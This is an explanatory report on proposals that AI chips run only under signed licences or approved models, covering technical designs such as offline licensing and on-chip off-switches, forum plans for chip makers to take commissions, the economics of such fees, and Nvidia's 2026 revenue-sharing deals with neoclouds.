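# What GPU makers would earn if only licensed AI could run on their chips: commissions, replacement sales and market concentration

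## How a chip licence would work, and who makes the chips

Under a hardware licensing regime, AI chips would by law work, or run a given AI model, only with an approval that the chip itself can check. No country has such a rule. AI safety researchers have proposed several versions, mostly to make stolen or smuggled chips useless or to let governments halt dangerous training. Some also argue that chip makers would profit. The makers would decide which models get approval, so they could take a commission (a percentage of revenue) from every company that sells an AI model. They could also sell a new chip to every owner whose old one could not check approvals.

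### From chip maker to model provider

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does the arithmetic of AI models, mainly multiplying large grids of numbers, far faster than an ordinary processor can. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the most common kind. Training a model means running that arithmetic over large amounts of data until the model's internal numbers, called weights, settle at useful values. Inference means running the trained model to answer a user.

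Nvidia, the largest maker, designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Next are the neoclouds, smaller companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips. Model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. They rent it from the clouds and sell access to their models. A commission would therefore usually be taken from the revenue of a company that is not a direct customer of the chip maker.

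Some companies fill more than one of these roles. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, and owns more computing capacity than anyone else. It rents out part of that capacity and builds its own models on the rest. SpaceX, which owns the model developer xAI, has agreed to rent one entire data centre and part of another to its competitor Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

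Epoch AI, a research group, estimates how many AI chips exist, who owns them and who uses them. It counts them in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, for example, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is based on paper specifications, so real performance can differ. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.7 million H100-equivalents used by OpenAI, 1.6 million by Google DeepMind, 1.2 million by Anthropic, 1.0 million by Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million by SpaceXAI. These total about 6.1 million, out of perhaps 16 million then running in data centres. The ranges are wide (DeepMind's runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million), but Epoch AI still estimates that the five used less than half of the total.

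The rest goes to smaller language-model companies, freely downloadable models, image and biology models, and the recommender systems that choose what appears in a social media feed. A commission on the best-known model providers would therefore miss most of the work that AI chips do, and a rule that chips run only approved models would have to specify how it treats recommender systems such as Instagram's.

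### A licence, step by step

The mechanism uses a pair of matching keys, which are long numbers. The approver keeps one key secret and uses it to sign messages. Anyone with the other key, which is public, can check that a signature is genuine but cannot use that key to produce one. A chip that stores the public key can therefore check whether an approval is genuine.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, turned this into a detailed design for "offline licensing", an idea that other researchers had sketched before him. He wanted something that a firmware update could deliver, firmware being the low-level software that starts and controls a chip. His licence is a small file with three main entries: the identity number of one chip, a serial number, and the number of clock cycles (the chip's ticks) that it permits. His example allows 10^15 cycles, which a chip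 running non-stop at two billion ticks a second would use up in about six days. The chip then works through these steps:

1. On starting, it checks that its firmware carries the chip maker's signature, so the owner cannot load a version without the licence check. A counter that only goes up blocks a return to older firmware.
2. It looks for a licence that names this chip, has a higher serial number than any it has used before, and bears a signature matching the approver's public key.
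3. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
4. If it finds one, it records the serial number in memory that the owner cannot easily alter, which stops the same file from working twice, and adds the permitted cycles to a meter.
5. The meter runs down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for the next licence.

The chips would not need an internet connection to be licensed. An owner could email a list of chip numbers to the regulator, and the licences could come back on a physical drive, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out.

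O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, treat the penalty for an expired licence as a separate component that could disable all of a chip's functions or only one, such as transfers to memory. They also cite a similar commercial scheme, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences that unlock certain functions of a processor. This is decent evidence that a chip company can charge for permission after the sale. But Intel charges the chip's owner for a feature, whereas a commission would take a share of what the owner earns with the chip.

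Petrie's design uses two signatures. The chip maker signs the firmware, so nobody can install the system without the maker. An approver signs the licences. Petrie thought the approver should probably not be the chip maker, which has a conflict of interest because refusing a customer brings bad publicity. In that version, the maker passes on approved licences from its servers but has no approvals to sell. The motive Petrie saw for makers was permission to sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise bar.

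### Approving a chip, an owner or a model

The file in Petrie's design names a chip. The decision behind it may concern the owner, since the regulator can ask who holds the chip, where and for what purpose before signing, but all of that happens in an office and the chip plays no part in it. Nor can the chip tell what it is running. Petrie chose to count clock cycles partly for this reason: his system only has to turn chips on or off, which he expected to be easier than the limits that Nvidia placed on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, where the chip had to recognise a type of work. (The digital licence is also a different thing from an export licence, which is a government's permission to ship the hardware abroad.)

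Restricting chips to approved models is much harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a "guarantee processor", a second processor that shares a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip and monitors the instructions and data passing in and out. The paper suggests using it to require an unexpired licence for computations with particular technical properties. This would suit a limit on the size of a training run fairly well, but a list of approved models less well, because the processor would have to recognise each model. The obvious method is a digital fingerprint of the weights, but any further training changes the fingerprint, so a provider would need fresh approval for every revision unless the law defined what counts as the same model.

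A simpler route would enforce the licence through cloud companies instead of the chip. They can already suspend a customer, restrict its use of chips or refuse to run an unapproved model. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates this as deployable today, but notes that customers can move to a cloud in another jurisdiction and that chips on a company's own premises escape it. Under such a law, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would be the natural gatekeepers and would probably receive any commission.

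### What exists and what is only a design

Ansari sorted 20 governance mechanisms by how close they are to use. Export controls and access checks by cloud providers already exist. Chips that meter their own use for a regulator and hardware off-switches still need research and have no working prototypes. Ansari cites an estimate that the leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take four more years for enough chips to have them. On those figures, a programme that began in January 2027 would finish between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035.

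In 2024, Petrie hoped for firmware licensing within a year. Some of the parts already existed, since Nvidia's documentation describes signed firmware and protection against reverting to older versions on the H100. But nobody has shown that the system would hold against an owner with physical access to the chip. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes new hardware to address that weakness. Thousands of small circuits, scattered across the chip, would each generate a random number and block some essential operation until the approver's signature on that number arrived. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Ten thousand such circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of the silicon in an H100, so manufacturing cost is unlikely to decide the makers' attitude.

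Whether there would be any replacement sales, meaning sales of new chips to owners whose existing ones the rule makes unusable, depends largely on which of the two designs is used. Firmware can be installed on chips that customers already own, so if regulators accept it, those chips don't need replacing. Circuits in the silicon can only come with new chips, so the law must either exempt the old ones or switch them off. Policy researchers lean towards firmware. O'Gara and colleagues call methods that fit existing chips "especially valuable", because the stock of chips without any mechanism grows every month.

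Nvidia publicly opposes the whole idea. In its August 2025 statement, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it says its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" and argues that a built-in switch would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. Part of the statement concerns secret controls, which a published licensing law would not involve. The rest opposes any hardwired switch beyond the user's control, which applies to a licence as well. The statement is weaker evidence of how Nvidia would respond to a law that paid it to run the switch, since nobody had made that offer.

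The closest existing system to a chip licence is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool that Nvidia will require neoclouds outside the United States to use. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that it covered over 100,000 GPUs at the end of November 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes it as read-only software that sends data on the chips to Nvidia. It has no described means of stopping a chip.

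### The starting position in late 2026

Nvidia's revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of that, 110 per cent more than a year before. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product, was 74.8 per cent. At that quarter's rate, annual data-centre revenue would be about $430 billion, so a new source of income would have to bring in $4.3 billion a year to add one per cent.

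Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of chip sales after direct costs, and it would keep nearly all of each dollar of commission. A commission would therefore raise its profit as long as each dollar collected reduces chip sales by less than about $1.33, assuming the lost sales would have earned the average margin.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips make up over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, based on data to late 2025. It also finds that the five hyperscalers held 71 per cent of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had about a quarter of the world's total, some 5 million H100-equivalents, of which almost 4 million were its own TPUs. Chinese companies had just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips. Nvidia has disclosed that its four or five largest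 customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. These buyers have unusual bargaining power, and several of them design their own chips.

### Three questions for the cases

Whether a commission adds to a chip seller's income depends on who bears the fee and on pass-through, the share of the fee that the payer recovers by charging its own customers more. A seller with a 75 per cent margin already collects a good part of what its chips are worth to their users. If the buyer must also hand over a share of its revenue, it may pay less for the chip, and the fee then replaces part of the price.

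Forced replacement would not always add sales, because some owners would have bought new chips soon anyway and a deadline would only bring those purchases forward. The stock of chips roughly tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the capacity sold by the end of that year was less than a year old. A strict rule would therefore make a lot of working hardware useless, giving its owners strong reason to oppose the rule. Compulsory orders would also add little for a maker that can already sell everything it produces, and Epoch AI described computing capacity as tight in May 2026, with rental prices up about 30 per cent in the year.

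The rule could entrench the leading maker if that company controlled approvals, because it could be slow to approve a competitor's hardware or could favour models that run best on its own. But Google would need nothing from Nvidia to run its TPUs unless the law made Nvidia the approver for everyone, and a fee only on Nvidia's chips would give every hyperscaler another reason to build its own.

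## The proposals that chip makers should approve AI models and take a cut

The idea that chip makers would want to be gatekeepers comes mostly from short, informal posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites where people interested in AI safety try out ideas. None of the posts estimates the money involved, and they differ on the motive. A 2025 plan relies on a commission and replacement sales, a 2023 post relies on rules that rival makers would struggle to meet, and a 2026 post leaves the motive open.

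### A plan modelled on the App Store

On 26 February, the pseudonymous ank (2025) invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to post proposals, however rough, in the thread *Share AI Safety Ideas*. A second thread of the same name followed about a month later, on LessWrong as well. The commission plan appears there in a comment, probably also by ank.

Under the plan, Nvidia and the other makers would first update the firmware of existing GPUs with a blacklist of dangerous models and a whitelist of approved ones. Owners would then have until a deadline to hand in their old GPUs for some money and buy new ones. Each new GPU would be a sealed box that runs an approved model, outputs only text or images, and needs an internet connection to keep its list current. After the deadline, the old GPUs would stop working, operating systems would block them, and the police would collect them. The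 whitelist would exclude agentic models, which act for the user by operating software or browsing the web.

The writer expects Nvidia to like this because it could take 15–30 per cent from OpenAI and other commercial providers, as Apple does in its App Store, and sell replacements for every GPU, which would "double NVIDIA's business". Free models would stay free. Each old chip needs replacing only once, so replacement sales would not double "all future cash flows", although the writer claims this at one point. Any lasting gain would have to come mainly from the commission.

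The replies were about security. One commenter objected that nobody can tell whether a model is safe even after its release, let alone before, and that people have usually found ways round blacklists of software and websites. The writer answered that antivirus programs also combine imperfect lists with rules of thumb and are still useful, and that some protection is better than none. The commenter then asked how a GPU could detect what it was being used for, since multiplying grids of numbers is the same operation in an AI model as in any other program. The writer proposed rebuilding the GPU as the sealed box and eventually putting all GPUs in a cloud run by international scientists. The commenter thought several claims were implausible or false, but that much of the plan pointed in the right direction.

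Nobody challenged the revenue claim, although the writer's own answers weaken it. If international scientists ran all the GPUs, Nvidia would no longer have millions of owners to sell replacements to, or any obvious right to a commission. The original plan had a milder version of this problem. The writer suggested that an international agency might run the approval server so that the rule would bind every maker, and that agency could also keep the fee.

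### Signed drivers and a green light

The earlier post, *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions* (porby, 4 June 2023), suggests restrictions on AI chips but no commission. The chips would accept only signed drivers (the software through which a computer controls a chip) and would disable themselves unless they regularly received a "green light" from a regulator. Owners would have to document the chain of custody, so that the regulator knew where each chip was and who had held it. Inspectors would visit data centres, sometimes at random, and owners who refused them would lose the green light. Cloud companies would have to check the identity of customers who rent large amounts of computing.

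According to porby, Nvidia would probably not oppose even onerous rules if they protected it from competition, and might push regulators towards harder tests that smaller makers could not afford. The post cites a precedent from computer graphics, where Nvidia developed features that its rivals handled badly, pressed for industry standards such as DirectX to include them, and then gave game developers strong incentives to use them. This motive is at least consistent with how companies behave, but the post offers no evidence about Nvidia's view of licensing, and porby disclaims any background in policy.

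A commenter raised two national security objections. The first was that a chip that needs online approval would not work on systems kept off the internet, as those holding classified or medical data often are. The second was that whoever controls the approvals could switch off critical infrastructure. The commenter compared the plan with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s. It would have let government agencies read messages, and few people adopted it.

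The first objection got a good answer, offline licensing, and another commenter described almost exactly the file that Petrie later worked out in detail. For systems where even offline licensing is impossible, porby proposed separate rules and added that Nvidia would be happy to divide its market further "at the right price". The second objection got a weaker answer, that American regulators would control the green light for American owners and other countries could set up their own agencies. This determines who controls the switch but doesn't remove the danger. If the rule covers every GPU, as the 2025 plan does, the danger extends beyond AI companies. Nvidia's statement against kill switches lists CT scanners and air traffic radar systems among the equipment that contains its GPUs.

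A footnote to *One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions* is more relevant to chip makers' earnings than the main text. In it, porby warned that Nvidia's biggest customers might become its competitors if its dominance became too extractive. Google's TPUs were the main example in 2023, and Google's large stock of them has grown without a licence fee to encourage it.

### The post that asks why Nvidia would agree

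In 2026 another LessWrong post, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposed that GPUs should refuse to load models that lack a safety certificate, similar to the certificates websites use to prove that they encrypt visitors' data. The post is concerned with open-weight models, because anyone can download them and nobody can monitor how people use them. No reliable test of a model's safety exists, so the certificate might only confirm that the file is the developer's original and not a version that someone has retrained for harm. The check could go into CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. It would apply only to very capable models, to spare researchers and hobbyists.

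The author then asks why Nvidia would add a feature that limits which models its chips can run, when growing demand for those chips has made it the leading company of the AI boom, but has no answer. In the comments, the author reports building a working demonstration on AMD's hardware and says that economic incentives and industry consensus seemed the biggest unanswered questions, ahead of the technology. One reader replies that some Nvidia GPUs can already prove to an outsider what software they are running, though experts have tested this far less than Apple's equivalent, but nobody discusses the incentives.

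The doubt is reasonable because people who run open-weight models also buy GPUs. If a rule blocked some of those models, Nvidia would lose those sales unless the owners switched to approved models on the same chips. The 2025 plan would not charge for free models, which avoids part of the problem. But it would make paid models more expensive relative to free ones, so some users would switch to free models, on which the chip maker earns nothing beyond the price of the chip.

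### What 15 to 30 per cent would bring in

Anthropic is now the largest of the companies that make their money mainly by selling models. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). A commission of 15–30 per cent on all of it would be $2.5–5.1 billion. OpenAI's revenue in the same quarter was about $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). The same commission on that would be $1.5–3 billion. The two companies have historically counted revenue differently, so the sum of the two is a little rough.

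The figure for comparison is Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion, from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The last row of the table is an estimate, explained below, of the two companies' revenue from using Nvidia's chips.

| Revenue subject to commission | Per quarter | At 15% | At 30% | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
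|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $17.0bn | $2.5bn | $5.1bn | 2.4–4.7% |
| OpenAI | $10.0bn | $1.5bn | $3.0bn | 1.4–2.8% |
| Both | $27.0bn | $4.0bn | $8.1bn | 3.8–7.5% |
| Both, on Nvidia chips only | $15.3–17.3bn | $2.3–2.6bn | $4.6–5.2bn | 2.1–4.8% |

A 30 per cent commission would need about $359 billion of model revenue a quarter to double Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or 13 times what the two companies earned. A 15 per cent commission would need 27 times what they earned. The commission is larger relative to profit, because it costs almost nothing to collect. Nvidia's gross profit was about $87 billion, so the $8.1 billion in the third row would increase it by 9 per cent. Doubling gross profit would take about $289 billion of model revenue at the 30 per cent rate.

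A thirteenfold rise isn't absurd, since Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, but Nvidia's sales are growing too. If model revenue kept rising at 47 per cent a quarter and Nvidia's data-centre revenue at 21 per cent, the latest rates for Anthropic and Nvidia, a 30 per cent commission would match data-centre revenue after a little over three years. The model companies would then be taking in some $4.5 trillion a quarter. OpenAI's revenue, however, has stalled. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) puts it at an annualised $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. That is $12.5 billion a quarter, on which a 30 per cent commission would be $3.75 billion.

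Nvidia's data-centre revenue is four times the revenue of its two best-known end users, so most of the money for its chips comes from investors and from the profits that cloud and internet companies make elsewhere, rather than from those users' sales. A commission on model sales would not give chip makers a share of either source.

The table leaves out other companies that sell models, notably Google, which runs its own mainly on TPUs. It also doesn't account for the plan's ban on agentic models, which would greatly reduce the base. The Straits Times attributes part of OpenAI's recovery to agents that automate customers' work, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) partly credits Anthropic's coding tool for the company's lead in sales.

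### Models that run on other makers' chips

A fee tied to Nvidia's chips would miss part of this revenue. Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and AMD's GPUs, and does not publish the split. The closest substitute is its list of contracts, which total $782–807 billion according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). About $251 billion of that, just under a third, is for Nvidia hardware, through deals with SpaceXAI, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda.

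These are future commitments over different periods, so a yearly rate may be a better guide. Tom's Hardware spreads the five largest deals over their terms and gets about $103 billion a year. The SpaceXAI and Microsoft deals account for roughly $44 billion of this, or 43 per cent. Most of that is SpaceXAI's $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which over a year is well over double the figure that Epoch AI had reported. The last row of the table applies the range of 31–43 per cent to Anthropic's present revenue and assumes, generously, that OpenAI runs everything on Nvidia. The Amazon contract may include some Nvidia chips, which would raise the figure.

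Even this is probably too high, because providers would move work to avoid the fee. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and had $16.3 billion of revenue, so serving cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue. A 15 per cent commission would roughly double the cost of serving a customer on an Nvidia chip, and a 30 per cent commission would triple it. With a 30 per cent commission, Anthropic could pay up to about three times as much for computing on a TPU before the Nvidia chip became cheaper.

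A gatekeeper might respond by claiming a share of all revenue from any model that had ever used its chips, even just for training, which takes far more of Anthropic's computing than serving does. To avoid this, the provider would have to keep the model off Nvidia's hardware entirely. That would be hard now, as Anthropic says customer demand exceeds the computing it can get, but it looks feasible over a few years. The Nvidia contracts, apart from Microsoft's, are the easiest for Anthropic to leave, and after early 2027 it can end the SpaceXAI deal on 90 days' notice.

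### What the chip price already collects

The sums so far treat the commission as extra money, but an argument that economists associated with the University of Chicago developed in the 1950s suggests that much of it would replace profit the chip maker could earn anyway. According to this single-monopoly-profit argument, in simple cases a company with a monopoly on one product can't earn a second monopoly profit by also controlling a product that customers use with it. Customers care about the total they pay, and the monopolist can already charge the most profitable total through the price of the first product.

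In an invented example of how this works for chips, an hour of chip time costs Nvidia $2 to supply. Model providers compete so hard that they sell at cost, and chip time is their only cost. At a price of P dollars an hour, users buy 10 − P million hours. Nvidia's profit in millions of dollars is (P − 2)(10 − P), which is highest when P is 6. Users then buy four million hours and Nvidia earns $16 million.

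If Nvidia takes a share t of the provider's revenue, a provider that sells an hour for P keeps (1 − t)P, which is the most it can pay for the chip time. Nvidia receives (1 − t)P for the chip time and tP in commission, so its total is still P. With a 30 per cent commission and the same $6 price to users, the chip price drops to $4.20 an hour, the commission brings in $1.80, and the profit is still $16 million. If Nvidia kept charging $6 for the chip time and also took 30 per cent, providers would have to charge users about $8.57, users would buy only 1.4 million hours, and Nvidia's profit would fall to about $9.4 million.

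Nvidia doesn't have a full monopoly, and it can currently sell everything it makes. With the number of chips fixed, the price to users depends on what they will pay for the limited supply. A commission wouldn't change that price, but it would reduce what a provider can afford to bid for the chips. If Nvidia is deliberately charging less than the market would bear, it could raise the chip price without any licensing law. Its most likely reason for restraint is the one in porby's footnote, that customers who feel squeezed will build their own chips. A commission would also squeeze the hyperscalers, which brought in $60.1 billion of the quarter's $107.6 billion.

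### When each company adds its own margin

The example assumed that providers make no profit of their own. A provider with few close competitors will add its own margin to a chip price that already includes Nvidia's. Economists call this double mark-up, or double marginalisation. With the same numbers but a single provider, Nvidia's most profitable chip price is again $6, the provider charges users $8, and users buy two million hours. Nvidia earns $8 million and the provider $4 million, for a total of $12 million, compared with $16 million in the first example. Users pay $2 more per hour.

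A commission can fix this, but only if Nvidia also charges much less for the chip. Suppose that Nvidia sells chip time for 80 cents, which is below cost, and takes 60 per cent of the provider's revenue. The provider now keeps 40 per cent of the revenue and pays 40 per cent of the true cost, so it maximises its own profit by charging $6, the price that is best for the two companies together. Nvidia makes $9.6 million and the provider makes $6.4 million. Both companies and the users are better off.

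The 2025 plan is very different because it adds the commission on top of the existing chip price. In the example, adding 30 per cent while the chip stays at $6 cuts Nvidia's profit from $8 million to about $4.8 million. Adding 15 per cent cuts it to about $7.8 million, and adding 10 per cent raises it by less than one per cent. The exact figures depend on the invented demand, but a large fee on top of an already high chip price generally reduces chip sales.

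### Where a commission would be new money

The single-monopoly-profit argument depends on an hour of chip time being worth about the same to every buyer, which is far from true in AI. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make, and one buyer can earn $45,000 with it and another $30,000. If Nvidia must charge both the same price, it does best at $30,000, making a profit of $40,000 on the two chips. If it also takes a 30 per cent commission on what buyers earn, it must cut the chip price to $21,000 to keep the second buyer, who then pays $30,000 in total. The first pays $34,500, and Nvidia's profit rises to $44,500. The commission brings in $22,500, but $18,000 of that replaces revenue lost by cutting the chip price, so Nvidia gains only $4,500.

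Charging by use is probably the best economic case for a commission. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic earned 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. A chip's earnings can therefore change fivefold within the same company. Nvidia already separates its customers more crudely, through a driver licence that, as porby notes, keeps data-centre customers away from its cheaper gaming chips.

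A more radical version would give the chip away and sell licenses for blocks of computation, much as some aircraft engine makers charge by the hour flown. The chip maker would then also earn money from recommender systems and open-weight models, which a share of model revenue misses. But an hour spent on a profitable coding tool would cost the same as one spent sorting holiday photos, so the chip maker would lose most of the advantage of taking a percentage.

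Buyers who are short of money give Nvidia another reason to take payment later. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, PYMNTS reports, and it has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Paying a low price for chips and a share of later revenue would suit such a company. Nvidia, with a net income of $65 billion in the quarter, could afford to wait. But cloud companies already provide much of this service by buying chips and renting them out by the month. Nvidia would gain only where it could finance customers more cheaply or judge the risk better than the cloud companies.

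The same contract would also share risk. A provider that pays a fixed price loses heavily if its customers don't arrive, so it may order fewer chips than it would like, and it might accept a higher expected total to pay less in a bad year. OpenAI's November revenue figure was nearly 20 per cent below the company's internal outlook for the quarter, and a chip maker taking a percentage would have seen its commission fall short by the same proportion. Nvidia is poorly placed to offer this insurance because its chip sales would fall in the same bad years as its commissions.

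Nvidia could also earn money from chips that customers already own if a law let it start charging a fee through a firmware update. Those chips are already paid for, so Nvidia wouldn't lose the sale or have to lower the price to make up for the fee. The gain would last only until owners replaced the chips. The money would come from companies that bought the hardware on other terms, and buyers would allow for the risk of another such change when they next ordered. The forum writers never mention this income, although it fits the first stage of the 2025 plan, in which existing GPUs get updated lists, better than the later stage, in which they stop working.

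### Who would bear the fee

The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. If it had paid a 15 per cent commission on all its revenue and changed nothing else, the loss would have been about $3.1 billion, or about $5.7 billion at 30 per cent. The loss came mainly from $5 billion of expensive short-term computing and a $2 billion charge for matching charitable donations, so it may not be typical. Anthropic's adjusted operating income, which leaves out some costs, was $2.5 billion, or 15 per cent of revenue, so a 15 per cent commission would have used up all of it.

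A provider would have to raise its prices by about 18 per cent to keep the same income per unit sold after a 15 per cent commission, and by 43 per cent after a 30 per cent one. How much of the commission it could pass on to users depends on whether its competitors pay it too. If every provider paid the same fee, most of it would probably reach users over time. If only providers using Nvidia's chips paid it, a provider using TPUs could keep its prices unchanged, and the others would have to absorb much of the fee or lose customers. OpenAI has also been cutting prices, which makes this a bad time for a competitor to raise them.

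Providers already pay one commission. Customers can buy Anthropic's models through their accounts with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and the cloud company keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) puts such sales at 48 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026. Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) estimates the 2025 fee at about 16 cents per dollar, which is within the range that the forum plan proposes for the chip maker. The cloud companies bring in customers in return, which a chip maker's approval would not do.

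Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026 after partner fees, marketing and the cost of serving customers. A 30 per cent commission would have left 36 cents. Computing for training, research and internal use took at least that much, so nothing would have been left for salaries.

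## Nvidia's 2026 deals for a share of cloud revenue

In July 2026 Nvidia began offering contracts that would pay it a commission on chips it had already sold. The contracts were not required by law, and the chips did not check whether the AI running on them was approved. The commission would come out of the rent a neocloud charges for its chips, so it would affect model providers only indirectly, through the price of computing. Even so, these deals are the closest thing to a real test of the claim that a chip maker would want a commission on top of the sale price, and they give some idea of what buyers would want in return.

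### A guarantee in exchange for a share

A neocloud has to spend billions of dollars on chips and data centres, often before it has signed enough customers to satisfy a lender. Nvidia had already helped CoreWeave with this problem. In September 2025, CoreWeave disclosed that Nvidia must, until 13 April 2032, buy any capacity that CoreWeave's customers leave unused (RCR Wireless, 2025). Asianet Newsable puts the agreement's initial value at $6.3 billion and notes that investors asked whether Nvidia was using its own balance sheet to support demand for its chips.

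The July scheme, the AI Compute Partnership, offers a similar guarantee to smaller companies and adds a fee. In its announcement, published by Zawya, Nvidia said it would earn its standard revenue from selling the chips and then a share of what the cloud company earns from them, which it called a "recurring, usage-linked earnings stream". *NVIDIA Disrupts Tech Supply Chain With New GPU Revenue Sharing Model* (Sweezy, 2026) described this on 2 July as tying GPU sales to long-term cloud earnings. *Nvidia reportedly expands financing push with revenue-sharing model for AI cloud providers* (Chen, 2026) says the scheme also aims to make Nvidia less dependent on the hyperscalers.

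Nvidia named two partners. Sharon AI, an Australian company, was to install up to 40,000 GB300 GPUs, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Firmus Technologies was building a campus on the Indonesian island of Batam for up to 170,000 GPUs, with 360 megawatts of power. As examples of demand, Nvidia mentioned Baseten, Fireworks AI and Together AI, which run and adapt models for other companies.

The Wall Street Journal reported the detailed terms in late August, in an article that Mint also carried. The neocloud buys the chips, and Nvidia promises to rent any capacity that other customers don't, so a lender can count on some revenue. Nvidia and the neocloud also agree on a base hourly rate for each GPU, which should cover the neocloud's costs, including staff, the data centre and chip depreciation. Nvidia takes 50 per cent of any revenue above that rate.

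Nvidia (2026) reported in its filing for the quarter to 26 July that, less than four weeks after the scheme was announced, it had promised to rent up to $36 billion of capacity, typically over six years. A neocloud can stop serving Nvidia whenever another customer offers a better rate, but Nvidia has no right to withdraw when rents fall. The commitment shrinks as other customers use the capacity, or as Nvidia uses it for its own research. Nvidia receives its share of revenue only "if certain criteria are met", presumably including the base rate.

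Almost none of the $36 billion is due before the end of January 2027. About $6 billion is due in the following twelve months, and the annual amount peaks at $8 billion the year after. Most of the capacity was therefore probably still to come when Nvidia described the scheme to investors in August. In the filing, Nvidia says only that the revenue share may contribute in the future.

### What the share would be worth

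The base rates are not public, but suppose the base rate is $2.00 an hour and the neocloud rents the chip out for $3.00. The extra dollar is split evenly, so Nvidia gets $0.50, or one sixth of the rent. If 40,000 chips, the most that Sharon AI planned, were rented for all 8,760 hours of the year, Nvidia would get about $175 million a year.

The fee's share of the rent is half of (1 − base rate ÷ rent), so it rises with the rent but never reaches 50 per cent. With a $2.00 base rate, the 15–30 per cent that the 2025 forum plan proposed would correspond to rents between $2.86 and $5.00.

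| Rent per chip-hour | Nvidia's share per hour | Share of the rent | 40,000 chips, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.00 | $2.00 | 33% | $701 million |
| $5.00 | $1.50 | 30% | $526 million |
| $3.00 | $0.50 | 17% | $175 million |
| $2.50 | $0.25 | 10% | $88 million |
| $2.00 | $0.00 | 0% | $0 |
| No customer; Nvidia pays $2.00 | −$2.00 | – | −$701 million |

Actual rents in 2026 were mostly higher than $3.00 for chips of this generation. Nvidia (2026), in *NVIDIA AI Factory Compute Is Becoming an Investable Asset Class*, puts cloud rates for its B200 at about $5.30 to $7.05 an hour. It says the price of the older H100 on one-year contracts rose from about $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. The article promotes Nvidia's chips to investors, so the company has a reason to pick flattering figures, but its other remarks also describe rising rents. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s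 Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in November that rents for the B300 had risen more than 60 per cent since its launch. Some customers renewing contracts for the H100's generation had agreed to pay twice their original rate.

Newer chips cost more to buy and run, so the base rate would be higher too. With a base of $3.00 and a rent of $6.00, Nvidia would get $1.50 an hour for each chip, a quarter of the rent, or $526 million a year from 40,000 chips.

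The scheme is still small next to Nvidia's other business. If Nvidia's $36 billion commitment covers every chip for six years at a base rate of $2.00 an hour, that is about 340,000 chips. At a rent of $3.00, they would bring Nvidia $1.5 billion a year. On the more generous assumptions of a $3.00 base and a $6.00 rent, the commitment covers only about 230,000 chips, but they would bring in $3 billion a year. These amounts are 0.3 to 0.7 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at the October quarter's rate. Kress told investors in August that the model could bring in "billions in revenue over the medium to long term", according to Asianet Newsable, and these estimates are consistent with that. To add one per cent to data-centre revenue at 50 cents per chip-hour, Nvidia would need nearly a million chips in constant use.

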